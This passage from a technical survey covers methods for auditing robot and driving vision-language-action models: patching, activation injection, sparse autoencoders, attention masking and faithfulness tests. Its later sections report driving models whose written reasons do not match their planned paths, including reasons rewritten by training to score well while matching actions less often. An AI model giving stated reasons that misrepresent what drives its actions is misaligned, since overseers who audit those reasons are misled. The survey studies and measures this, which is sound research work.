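This estimate assumes the score changes linearly with the activation, which holds only for small changes. Suppose the score depends on a single activation as M = (a − 1)², and the corrupted value is 0, where the gradient is −2. If the clean value is 0.1, the estimate is −0.2 and the true effect is −0.19. If the clean value is 2, the estimate is −4, but the true effect is zero because the score is 1 at both values.

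Wulff and Cangelosi checked the estimate against real patching in two models, using altered instructions. The correlation between the two was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. The worst errors came from instructions that swapped directions, such as "left" for "right". At several layers of π0.5, the estimate was close to zero while patching showed a strong effect.

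This weakens part of the researchers' map of where π0.5 uses language, since they drew it mainly from the estimates and patched only selected layers. Their map for GR00T N1.7 is better supported. In that model, swapped directions had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement while barely changing the overall pattern of activations, so the size of an internal change is a poor guide to its importance. They ran no rollouts, so neither map shows whether the robot would have ended up somewhere else. Before relying on the estimate, an auditor should patch a sample of layers in the model under audit.

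### Copying one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues extended patching from single predictions to complete rollouts. They recorded a policy's activations while it did task A, then put them into the same policy at every step while it looked at the scene for task B:

H(B, ℓ, t) ← H(A, ℓ, t), for the chosen layers ℓ and every time step t.

They reasoned that a policy with a general concept of task A would look for A's object in the new scene, while one that had memorised a movement would repeat A's path. The whole study covers more than 420,000 rollouts with five VLAs and ACT, a small policy without language that served as a control.

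To inject task A into π0.5 during task B, researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. The robot followed task A's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed task B in 2.6%. SmolVLA followed the injected task in 52.1% of episodes. The researchers judged which task the robot followed by comparing the direction of its movements with those of both tasks. The main figures exclude near-ties, which makes a large difference for some models.

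| Model | Followed injected task, near-ties left out | Near-ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8%* |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7%* |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

*Measured from the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded action.

Two of the comparisons are weaker than they look. The injection left ACT's output identical to the last digit, so its 0% rate is not evidence of how a policy without language behaves. In SmolVLA, the software let the team replace only part of the live signal that each layer passes on. The team attributes SmolVLA's resistance to its architecture, but the milder intervention could also explain it.

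They repeated the test with π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. With the injection, the arm carried out the recorded task instead of the instructed one in 44 of 52 trials. It did so in none of 49 trials without the injection, and in one of 48 with random activations of the same size. Then they moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials the gripper still went to the recorded place and closed and released there, either on empty air or on another block that was in that spot.

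Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why they fail when objects move. For π0.5 the experiment can't support that conclusion, because the injection forces a replay whatever the policy does unaided. After the last layer of the expert, only a fixed conversion into motor values remains. π0.5 takes ten small steps from its starting noise x₀, in directions v₁ to v₁₀, so the recorded movement was

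movement A = x₀(A) + (v₁ + … + v₁₀) / 10.

Overwriting the last layer fixes all ten directions, so the injected run produces

x₀(B) + (v₁ + … + v₁₀) / 10 = movement A + x₀(B) − x₀(A).

This result includes neither the camera image nor the cup's position. The team's own check confirms this, since the output matched the recorded action exactly when they reused the recorded noise. They always reused that noise on the real arm, so the gripper could hardly have gone anywhere but the recorded place.

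Several supporting results fit this reading equally well. The rate stayed at 54 out of 54 whether π0.5 had trained on 168 demonstrations or 1,693, as it would if the outcome were guaranteed. The test with random activations shows that the replay needs the recorded content, but it doesn't show what that content represents. Blending recorded and live activations is a little more informative because it leaves the cameras some influence, although a blend at the last layers mainly mixes two finished commands. The robot followed the recording in 34 of 35 episodes when half the blend was recorded, and in 4 of 35 when a quarter was.

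The trial without injection was the most informative. Given the recorded task's instruction, the unaltered policy reached for the moved object at its new position. This agrees with the earlier finding that π0.5 reaches targets less than 20 centimetres from their training position. The evidence that π0.5 falls back on memorised positions when objects are moved farther comes from experiments that moved objects without altering the policy, and injection adds little to it.

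A better test would inject activations at an early layer, so that later layers can still use the camera images. The edit to the filler words at layer 2 is a good candidate. The auditor could move the object, apply the edit, and see where the arm goes. If it went to the object's new place, the edited activations would encode which object to pick up. Going to the old place would mean either that they encode a location or that the later layers supply one from memory.

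### Sparse autoencoders on robot policies

Patching shows that a layer matters but not what it represents. A sparse autoencoder tries to break the layer's activations into parts that a person can name. In Grant and colleagues' version, the network turns an activation h into a longer list of feature values z and then rebuilds it:

z = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = Wᵀz + b.

TopK keeps the 64 largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the rebuilt activation ĥ as close to h as possible. It uses no human labels, so the features have to be named afterwards.

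To name features, they compared tasks that involve a concept, such as "bowl" or "open", with tasks that don't. They scored each feature as d × f, where d is the difference between its average activity in the two groups, in standard deviations, and f is the share of samples in which it is active. Across more than 520 autoencoders, the method produced labels for 79 concepts.

Such labels can be wrong. In LIBERO's Long suite, only one of the ten tasks counted as an example of "interact". The top feature for that concept perfectly separated this task from the other nine, but so would a feature for anything else unique to the task, such as an object or the table layout. On the Object suite, π0.5's success rate stayed at 93% when the team switched off a feature chosen for its concept. Switching off a feature chosen because it tracked the arm's movements lowered success by 14 points.

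The autoencoder can also lose information that the robot needs. π0.5 represents a chunk of 50 future actions with 50 tokens, which stand for successive moments of a movement. Averaging the tokens' activations before training, as researchers sometimes do with words, removes the differences between those moments, such as the difference between approaching the cup and closing the gripper. When the average replaced each token's own activation, success across the four suites fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the autoencoder had captured over 95% of the variation in its training data. Autoencoders that handled each token separately kept success at 81.3%.

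How the result goes back into the network also matters. The collapse occurred when the rebuilt activation replaced the original. In small tests on three other models, adding only the edit to the original activation raised the success rate with averaged tokens from almost zero to between 73% and 100%. The team didn't report results for this variant on π0.5.

Jin and colleagues found a similar problem in OpenVLA without any averaging. At layer 16, their autoencoder captured 99.9% of the variation, yet the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero when the rebuilt activations replaced the originals. OpenVLA picks each motor value from 256 steps, so a tiny error can make it pick the wrong one, and the errors accumulate as the robot moves. Before interpreting any feature, an auditor should run the policy on the rebuilt activations and report the success rate next to the reconstruction error.

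### Features tied to events in the movement

Instead of starting from concepts, Jin and colleagues look for features that change when something happens. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find key moments in each rollout from the gripper's path alone. These are the fewest points that, joined by straight lines, stay close to the full path.
2. Group similar moments by camera image, robot state and progress through the task, and keep the groups that occur in at least half of a task's rollouts.
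3. Score each feature by how clearly it spikes, switches on or switches off around these moments.
4. Switch off the top features one at a time and run the policy again.

The events come from the gripper's path, so nobody has to hand-pick features that look meaningful. But the method misses events that leave the path unchanged, such as an object slipping.

Editing a feature adds only the resulting change in the autoencoder's reconstruction to the original activation, h′ = h + ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original), which preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. In the last layer of OpenVLA, switching off event-related features lowered success by an average of 19.2 points. Switching off features chosen for high average activity lowered it by about 4 points, and switching off random features did not lower it. Ranking features by their relation to events therefore identified features that this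 policy uses.

The event ranking was less useful in π0.5. Switching off single features in the backbone had almost no effect. In the action expert, switching off the top features from any ranking brought success close to zero at most layers, so the event ranking had no advantage over picking the most active features.

The features also don't appear to be specific to their events. When the team suppressed a feature, OpenVLA's success fell by 17.8 points on the task the feature came from and by 17.3 points on an unrelated task. With milder suppression, π0.5's success fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points, respectively. These features probably contribute to reaching and grasping in general. The autoencoder's directions also weren't unique in lowering success. In one π0.5 comparison, suppressing the selected feature lowered success from 99% to 77%, while an equally large change along a direction from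 principal component analysis, a much simpler method, lowered it to 79.5%.

Retraining the autoencoder with another random seed also changes the list of top features. Between any two seeds, at most two of the top five features matched, although switching off each new set in π0.5 did similar damage. Auditors can report that a layer contains features the policy needs, but a label like "feature 980" identifies a feature only within one autoencoder.

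### Whether a feature does what its label says

Increasing a feature labelled "slow" should make the robot slower but still able to do the task. This is a stricter test of the label than making the robot fail, which is easy. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried this without training an autoencoder. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers adds a fixed vector to the activations. They compared that vector with the model's vocabulary, named the neuron after the words that matched best, and held groups of neurons with related names at a high value while the robot moved.

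In simulation, steering the "fast" group of neurons moved OpenVLA's gripper 27.73% farther on average than steering the "slow" group. On a real UR5 arm running π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, the "low" group produced the lowest lifts and the "slow" group the slowest predicted movements. Steering random neurons had little effect, and adding the word to the instruction had less effect than steering. But steering the "high" and "fast" groups produced movements much like those without intervention. Häon and colleagues suggest that the normal movement may already have been high and fast, but this hasn't been tested. The real-arm results therefore support only two of the four labels, with ten rollouts each.

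Jin and colleagues applied the same method to colour words in π0.5. They told a real arm to "approach the chips" and increased the activation of either "red" or "yellow" neurons. The arm didn't consistently go to the matching chips, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. Their result doesn't refute the earlier one, because they used a different model and tested choice of object instead of change of speed. But it does show that the effect on behaviour needs to be tested even when a list of words looks convincing.

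Their own features had similar limits. Amplifying one by half made π0.5 lift a bowl about 0.9 centimetres higher. Amplifying the same feature under an unrelated instruction didn't raise the lift, so it could adjust a movement already under way but not start one. In another experiment, a feature they picked at random raised the lift by 6.1 centimetres, nearly as much as the 7.2 centimetres from one they selected.

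*VLA-Trace* tests coarser labels, such as "the image pathway" and "the text pathway", by blocking attention along each. When the action tokens of π0.5 couldn't attend to the images, success fell to between 0% and 4%. When they couldn't attend to any text, it fell by an average of about 14 points over the four suites. Blocking only the instruction's words lowered success by 1.3 points, so most of the loss must have come from other text tokens, such as the marker that opens the sequence. OpenVLA failed completely without access to the text.

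The same experiments show that blocking a pathway can make it look more necessary than it is. On the Long suite, π0.5's success fell to 0% when images and text couldn't exchange information in the backbone, but rose to 71.5% when the researchers also stopped the action tokens from attending to the text. The first block probably left the text tokens in a state that caused the action expert to produce wrong actions, since the policy could often succeed without the exchange. The worked example in the next section uses such blocks to trace one error.

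### Costs and use on driving models

The methods' computing requirements vary widely. Naming neurons by their words requires no extra training data. Jin and colleagues trained each autoencoder in a few hours on a data-centre graphics processor, but they needed a separate one for every layer and task suite. Grant and colleagues used about 10,000 processor-hours and stored 7.1 terabytes of data.

Rollouts often take the larger share of resources. At five rollouts per task, testing one feature at one strength on a ten-task suite takes 50 rollouts, and testing all 1,024 features of a small autoencoder would take 51,200. Edits can also be dangerous on a real robot. Jin and colleagues limited the strength of theirs because badly chosen values can cause large, sudden movements.

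All the experiments in this section used real or simulated robot arms. The closest tests on driving models appear in earlier sections. *CADET* deleted the internal vectors of individual road users in SparseDrive, and *VLG-Drive* replaced the image features that received the most attention. Both changed what the planner received and measured how far the planned path moved, but neither traced a fact from layer to layer.

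An auditor could apply patching to a driving model with little modification. The clean and corrupted inputs would be the same frame with and without a pedestrian, and the effect would be measured by how far the trajectory shifts. Copying the last layer of a planner reproduces the recorded path even if the road ahead is empty, so the auditor would have to avoid this problem, which also arises in the injection experiments.

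## Worked example of a robot arm that attends to a moved object but reaches for its old place

Blocking a route through a network can show where an error comes from, but the auditor first has to establish what kind of error it is. Zhang and colleagues did both in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, their study of robot arms that reach for where an object used to be. They began with six models, narrowed the possible explanations one test at a time, and then used the diagnosis to repair one model, π0.5.

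### Whether the scene or the instruction picks the place

The team first asked what sends the arm to the old place. They ran five pick-and-place tasks from LIBERO's Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed, counting a first close on the requested object as a reach. An object's training place is where it stood in the demonstrations whenever it was the target.

The first test was the LIBERO-PRO position test by Zhou and colleagues, which swaps the requested object with another. Together, five of the six models closed the gripper at the object's training position in 796 of 800 rollouts and never reached the requested object. The sixth, π0.5, closed the gripper at the training position in 121 of 200 rollouts and reached the moved object in 42.

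This test can't show whether the arm is following the scene or the object's name, because the requested object's training place is also where the arm always went in that scene. Either shortcut would lead it there. So the team also left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object, such as tomato sauce in the scene of the soup task. An arm that follows a scene shortcut still goes to the soup, while one that follows an instruction shortcut goes to where the tomato sauce stood when it was the target. Only a grounded policy goes to the sauce itself. The table shows where the gripper first closed.

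| Model | Rollouts | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's training place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA (a small model built for speed) mostly take the scene shortcut, so the instruction hardly affects where they go. The three π models mostly take the instruction shortcut, so language does affect their actions. The test doesn't show whether any of the six could find the requested object in the image.

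π0.5 fits its label less neatly than the table suggests. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, researchers also asked π0.5 for a different visible object, and it went for the scene's usual target in 86.5% of simulated trials and 80.8% of trials on a real robot. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of scenes. The Object suite has only two training places, so the requested object's training place is often where the scene's usual target now stands, and both shortcuts then lead to the same object. Zhang and colleagues used only combinations that keep the places apart. That overlap is unlikely to explain a rate as high as 86.5%, though, so π0.5 probably takes the scene shortcut at times as well.

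### Whether the model can still find the object

A robot arm may reach for an object's old place because its network fails to locate the moved object, or because the network locates it but still sends the arm to the old place. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues moved each of nine objects to six new places. They measured how strongly the tokens of an object's name attended to the image patches showing it, as a multiple of the average attention across the image.

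In π0.5, this attention was 6.4 times the average. The name of another object in the scene gave the same patches only 1.3 times the average, so they didn't attract attention merely by being conspicuous. In the four other models that the team measured, the object's own name gave between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average. (They did not measure TurboVLA.)

The three π models share a vision-language model, PaliGemma, and later trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations. PaliGemma's attention follows moved objects. Before LIBERO training, π0.5's attention also follows them, but the attention of π0 and π0-FAST does not. This difference must therefore come from the models' earlier robot training rather than from the LIBERO demonstrations.

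Even π0.5 doesn't locate every object. In all ten frames that the team checked, the BBQ sauce received more attention under another object's name than under its own. *Encoded but Not in Control* illustrates poor grounding in π0.5 with an example in which attention stays on the tomato sauce after the instruction changes to BBQ sauce. This helps reconcile the two studies, which seem to disagree, because both find weak grounding for the BBQ sauce and the example is little evidence about other objects.

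### Closing one route at a time

π0.5's attention to the moved object didn't show that it used the object's position to guide its movement. Either the position had no influence on the movement, or it had some influence and something else outweighed it.

The action tokens of π0.5 can get information about the instruction from image tokens that have already attended to it (the grounding route) or directly from the instruction's own tokens (the direct route). Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer and at every refinement step, while keeping the images and the instruction unchanged.

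They also checked that each mask worked. With the grounding route closed, reordering the words of the instruction no longer changed the image tokens. With the direct route closed, overwriting the keys and values of the instruction tokens no longer changed the movement.

If the movement didn't depend on the object's position, closing the grounding route would leave the number of reaches unchanged. If the direct route pulled the arm towards the old place, closing that route would produce more reaches. The team ran 200 rollouts with swapped objects in each condition.

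| Route closed | Reached the moved object | Closed at its training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Closing the grounding route cut the number of reaches from 29 to 0, which rules out the first explanation because those 29 reaches depended on that route. Closing the direct route raised the number to 64, which shows that the direct route had been pulling the arm away from the object. Closing both routes left only 4 reaches, so the additional reaches also depended on the grounding route. A repeat with 250 rollouts per condition gave 35 reaches with no route closed, 0 without the grounding route and 71 without the direct route.

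The same masks had a different effect on π0, which still went to the training place in 198 of 200 rollouts and never reached the object, even with its direct route closed. Closing this shortcut doesn't help a model whose image tokens give it no usable location for the named object.

Another team's patching experiments, reported in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), support the role of the grounding route. The team copied activations between runs that differed in the requested object or had the objects' positions swapped. They found information about the target's location in the image tokens of π0.5, but also in its later text tokens. The direct route may therefore carry some current visual information along with the remembered place.

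To test what the direct route carries, Zhang and colleagues gave the two routes different instructions. In the soup task, the gripper first closed at the soup's training place in 29 of 50 rollouts when the action tokens had access to the soup instruction, and in 9 when they had access to another object's instruction or none. With the soup instruction, the count was still 29 of 50 when the image tokens had access to no instruction, so the direct route alone was enough to bring the arm to the old place. The team ran this test on only two tasks, and in the orange juice task it was the other object's instruction that brought the arm to that object's training place.

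### Why the direct route looks harmless in familiar scenes

After the team blocked the direct route, π0.5 still reached the right object in 199 of 200 rollouts when every object was in its training place. An auditor who saw only this result would conclude that the route hardly matters. The ablations in *VLA-Trace*, which used the original scenes, suggested something similar.

The result resembles the case of two stopped cars, either of which is enough to force a halt. In a familiar scene, the grounding route leads to the object and the direct route leads to the object's usual place. These are the same spot, so either route alone can guide the arm there. In the longer repeat, the arm still reached it in 249 of 250 trials with the direct route closed, and in 213 with the grounding route closed. The routes lead to different places only when the object moves, so the auditor has to run the masking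 test on moved objects.

### Why the study counts both 42 and 29 reaches

Zhang and colleagues report two totals for how often the unmodified π0.5 reached the moved object in 200 rollouts, because they used two counting rules and two sets of runs. In the BBQ sauce and butter tasks, the swap moves the requested object to the suite's other training location. An arm that closes its gripper there may have located the object or may have just gone to a familiar spot.

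Only the looser rule counts these closes as reaches. The first set of runs had 28 clear reaches and 14 ambiguous ones, for a loose total of 42. For the masking experiment, the team ran the unmodified model again and got 29 clear reaches and 14 ambiguous ones. The strict total for those runs is 29, and the loose total would be 43.

The strict totals understate how often the arm found the object, because they are out of all 200 rollouts, but only the 120 from the other three tasks can count as strict reaches. In those 120, closing the direct route raised the share of reaches from 24% to 53%. Under the looser rule, the totals are 43 with no route closed, 6 without the grounding route and 104 without the direct route, so the conclusion is the same under either rule. The looser count also explains how the model completed 81 tasks with only 64 strict reaches.

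### Turning the two masks into a repair

Closing the direct route still left most rollouts without a reach, so the team also strengthened the grounding route. Their method, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), leaves the model's weights as they are and changes how it generates a movement. At each of the ten refinement steps, π0.5 predicts a velocity v, the direction in which to change the noisy movement. PSG computes this velocity twice more, once with each route masked, and takes the differences:

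v_g = v − v(main-camera image tokens cannot read the object names)

v_d = v − v(action tokens cannot read the instruction)

The first difference is the contribution of grounding, and the second is the contribution of the direct route. PSG then replaces v with

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d,

where a = 5 and b = 1. The gripper's opening and closing keep their original values.

Here is an invented example in one dimension, in which positive values point to the moved object and negative values to its old place. Suppose v is −0.3, the velocity without grounding is −0.4, and the velocity without the direct route is 0.1. Then v_g is 0.1 and v_d is −0.4, so

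ṽ = −0.3 + 5 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6.

The arm now heads for the object, although PSG has received no information about where the object is.

Across all ten Object tasks with swapped positions, π0.5 reached the requested object in 22.0% of rollouts without PSG and 52.6% with it. Its success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The 16.6% baseline is credible because Chen and colleagues measured 18.2% for π0.5 on this test, and Singh and Kanjilal measured 19.5%. On the original LIBERO tasks, success fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. Each query took about 0.25 seconds with PSG and about 0.16 without it.

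Results from an existing method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, show why the routes need separate treatment. The method amplifies the effect of the whole instruction, including the shortcut, and left success at 16.4%. In the soup task, it reduced reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the gripper's first closes were on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place.

PSG also had little effect in the cases where the diagnosis implies it should have little effect. It added no reaches for the BBQ sauce, and in π0 it raised the reach rate only from 0% to 1.2%. These results support the diagnosis better than the average gain does, because a change that just made the arm explore more would probably have helped in these cases too.

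### Remaining failures and limits of the evidence

The repaired policy still fails in 59% of rollouts, and its success rate varies widely between tasks. It always succeeds with the butter and the cream cheese, but never with the salad dressing, BBQ sauce, ketchup or tomato sauce. Some failures happen after the arm has reached the right object. With PSG, the arm reached the orange juice in all 50 rollouts but completed the task in only 7.

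Some of the measured gain may also come from tuning, because Zhang and colleagues chose a and b on tasks and starting arrangements that overlap with the ones they report. In the 280 rollouts where neither the task nor the starting arrangement was used for tuning, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%, which is a better estimate of how PSG would perform on new tasks. A developer who can retrain the policy has better options than PSG. RageVLA, which Singh and Kanjilal trained on rearranged scenes, scores 94% on the full swap test.

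Distance also remains a problem. When the team moved objects in LIBERO's Goal suite by more than 30 centimetres, PSG raised the share of objects the arm reached from 24% to 50%, but success rose only from 6% to 13%. Replacing the grounding term with a push towards the object's true position raised reaches to 81%, so at that range the policy's own signal is often too weak or badly aimed.

The masks don't completely separate vision from memory. With both routes closed, no instruction reaches the action tokens, yet in 160 of 200 rollouts the gripper still closed for the first time at one of the suite's two training places. The images alone must be enough to send the arm there. PSG acts only on the effects of the instruction, so it can't remove this tendency.

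All the masking results come from simulation with one type of robot arm and five tasks. They cover only π0.5 and π0, which share a design and a vision-language backbone. Trials on real robots have reproduced the tendency to pick up the usual object, but they did not test these two routes. An auditor of another model, or of π0.5 on a real arm, would have to repeat the moved-object test and the masking before attributing an error to the direct route.

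## Checking whether a driving model's stated reasons match what it does

Some driving VLAs write down a reason before they plan a path. Reading it is much easier than blocking routes through the network, but the stated reason may not be why the car acted. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, for example, write a short explanation with each plan, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck". This explanation is faithful only if the truck caused the car to move right. The model could also have moved right because of its recent steering or the navigation instruction, and written a sentence that happens to suit the scene.

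### How the reason reaches the path

In the design described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the vision-language part takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a reason of about 40 tokens. An action expert then generates the path. The reason is only one of the expert's inputs, like the written subtask in π0.5, so the path can depend on the reason but also come directly from the images or the recent motion.

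Other models connect their text to their planned path differently. AutoVLA writes a longer chain of reasoning and then generates its path as action tokens in the same sequence. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, but its planner receives a learned vector instead of the text.

### The developers' case for written reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* argues that written reasons make decisions readable, allow safety checks during driving and give training a richer signal than the recorded path. It criticises earlier collections of driving explanations for vague advice, irrelevant remarks about sunny weather, and causes that appear only later in the video. To avoid these faults, NVIDIA's annotators marked the relevant objects in the two seconds before a decision before looking at what the car did next. They then chose the car's decision from a fixed list and wrote a sentence linking it to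 those objects. A language model labelled most of the data by a similar procedure.

Models trained on these reasons drove better. In difficult scenes, the best of six sampled paths lay 0.87 metres on average from the human driver's, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained on paths alone. In 75 simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. But the two models differed both in their training and in what they wrote while driving, so the gain doesn't show that the path depends on the stated reason.

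For the newer and larger Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA recommends using the model's stated reasons to find difficult clips and to work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action generation. NVIDIA also uses these reasons in its safety validation. The diagnosis can be wrong if the model's path doesn't depend on its stated reason.

NVIDIA's results show that training a driving model to give better reasons can make those reasons match its actions less often. When reinforcement learning rewarded only the quality of the reasons, the quality score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of reasons that matched the path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for matching raised that share to 0.85. These figures come from a small model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the matching score seems to use the same rule-based comparison that the training rewarded.

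### Editing the reason while the images stay fixed

In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues published a two-sided test of AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They first edited each model's reason and had it plan again from the same images. They used five edits:

- delete removes the text;
- filler replaces it with the same number of meaningless tokens;
- swap inserts the decision from another scene;
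- mistake has a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right";
- negate reverses the decision with a fixed template, such as a statement that the path is clear and the car need not stop.

A path may shift merely because the wording is different. The team therefore also had each model plan from a paraphrase with the same meaning, and subtracted that shift:

effect = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase.

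If reversing the stated decision moved the path by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing it moved the path by 0.3 metres, the effect of the change in meaning would be 0.6 metres.

The second control is the team's camera-blanking test, described earlier. The table gives each average effect as a percentage of the shift that blanking caused in the same model. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are sets of recorded drives.

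| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to whether they had any normal text than to its content. This may partly be a reaction to unfamiliar input, since missing or meaningless reasons are probably rare in their training data. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reason had almost no effect on its path, while all three changes to the reason's content moved the path. The mistake edit moved it most, by 19.46% of the blanking shift, or 0.64 metres averaged over the path and 2.1 metres at its end.

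Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled. The percentage is a poor measure of this coupling, because blanking every camera is a much more drastic change than reversing one decision. A nudge within a lane may move a car by only half a metre, so a model could follow the edited reason perfectly and still score below 20%. A safe model should also resist a false reason, for example by braking for a pedestrian its cameras show even when the reason has been changed to "the road is clear". The test does show that Alpamayo-1.5's path depends partly on the content of its stated reason.

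Chembu and colleagues, however, gave Alpamayo-1.5 several incompatible reasons for one scene, and its path stayed the same each time. Both results can be right, because an average over hundreds of scenes may include many in which the reason has no effect. An auditor should therefore test a large sample of scenes and report the spread of the effects as well as their average.

### Changing the scene and letting the model start again

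For the other half of the test, Manalu and colleagues edited the images to remove the object named in the reason. They let three of the models (all but ORION) write a new reason and plan a new path. The new reasons no longer mentioned the removed object, so the original mentions had depended on the images.

The paths didn't always match the new reasons, though the team doesn't report how often this happened. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, yet it planned nearly the same path. The truck was evidently not needed for that path, although something else in the scene could have caused the same movement.

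Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into recorded scenes, directly in the car's path. In most scenes with an inserted pedestrian, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 wrote that the car should slow down or stop for the pedestrian, but the planned path usually didn't brake enough. The lowest collision rate was about 62% of planned paths, for Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead. The cars had room to stop, since none was travelling faster than 40 km/h. At that speed, hard braking takes about 8 metres, and the pedestrian would have been about 22 metres away.

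The researchers then swapped the reasons between the original and edited scenes. Showing the models the object improved safety more than giving them a reason that mentioned it. When the object was in view, the matching reason made the path safer still, but both models collided in most cases even when explicitly instructed to stop immediately. This fits the editing test, in which the reason had some influence, but less than the images. The study scored only one plan per scene, so it can't show whether a car that kept replanning would have braked a moment later.

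### Whether the car went left or right as stated

Manalu and colleagues also took every scene in which the stated reason included a move to the left or right and checked whether the unedited path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's path did in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121.

For the Alpamayo models, this measure may be misleading. Their training decisions include an in-lane nudge, which *Alpamayo-R1* defines as a temporary offset within the lane, and they plan in coordinates fixed to the car's starting position and heading. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second along a road that bends gently to the right with a radius of 500 metres. In 6.4 seconds, the length of an Alpamayo plan, it covers 64 metres, and the bend carries it sideways by about

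64² / (2 × 500) = 4.1 metres.

If the car nudges half a metre to the left around a parked van and returns to the middle of its lane, the path still ends 4.1 metres to the right. The measure counts this as a contradiction, although the car did what its stated reason described. On a bend to the left, the measure would count a leftward nudge as a match even if the car never made it.

If bends to either side are equally common, temporary nudges would match about half the time by this measure. The Alpamayo results, 46% and 49%, are what chance would produce. Meaningless reasons would give the same result, so the measure can't show whether these models' nudges match their stated reasons. How much this matters depends on how many of the scenes involved nudges rather than turns or lane changes, but the study's published examples of mismatches are nudges.

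The measure suits AutoVLA better. The median endpoints of its left and right paths were 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that most were turns or large sideways moves. But its high agreement doesn't make its reasons faithful, because its path changed little when the researchers altered the stated decision. The reasons and paths probably match because both follow from the same inputs, such as AutoVLA's driving instruction.

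An auditor can avoid the problem with bends by measuring the car's distance from the lane centre as it passes the obstacle. If there is no map, the auditor can change "left" to "right" in the model's stated reason and compare the two planned paths. The bend affects both paths almost equally, so its effect largely cancels out. The editing test already produces such pairs, so the auditor only has to record the direction of the shift along with its size.

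### Whether reasoning is a by-product of planning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) propose a general explanation for such mismatches: current training methods produce reasoning as a by-product that has little influence on the plan. They call this the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis. The team trained versions of one vision-language model on about 50,000 scenes from recorded drives, withholding different information from each. The scores below, out of 100, compare the planned paths with the recorded ones over three seconds.

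| Information and output | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, motion and navigation data, written reasoning | 92.6 |
| The same without written reasoning | 92.6 |
| Motion and navigation data only | 92.9 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.6 |

The team also replaced the decision in the first model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the model's score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. They then mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion. In every sample they inspected, the model's reasoning still fitted the images, while the path followed the altered history. For example, the reasoning supported a left turn while the path went right.

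The equal scores are weaker evidence than the mirrored histories. As on nuScenes, a model can score high by continuing the car's past motion, which leaves almost no room for reasoning to help. The mirrored histories make the text and the path disagree within the same output. The training data may also have contributed to this disagreement. GPT-4.1 was given the human driver's future path when it wrote the reasoning, so the models learned from justifications of a known outcome.

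The hypothesis fits these models well, and AutoVLA and ORION to some extent, but it doesn't fully hold for Alpamayo-1.5, whose path responded to all three changes of content. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 differs from Alpamayo-R1 only in having had more reinforcement learning. If so, such training can strengthen the reason's influence on the path.

### Training for faithful reasons

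Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They trained a critic called Pinocchio to detect contradictions, then rewarded a driving model for avoiding them. The driving model writes a scene description, a justification and a decision before it gives a path. Pinocchio estimates the probability c that each of five pairs is consistent:

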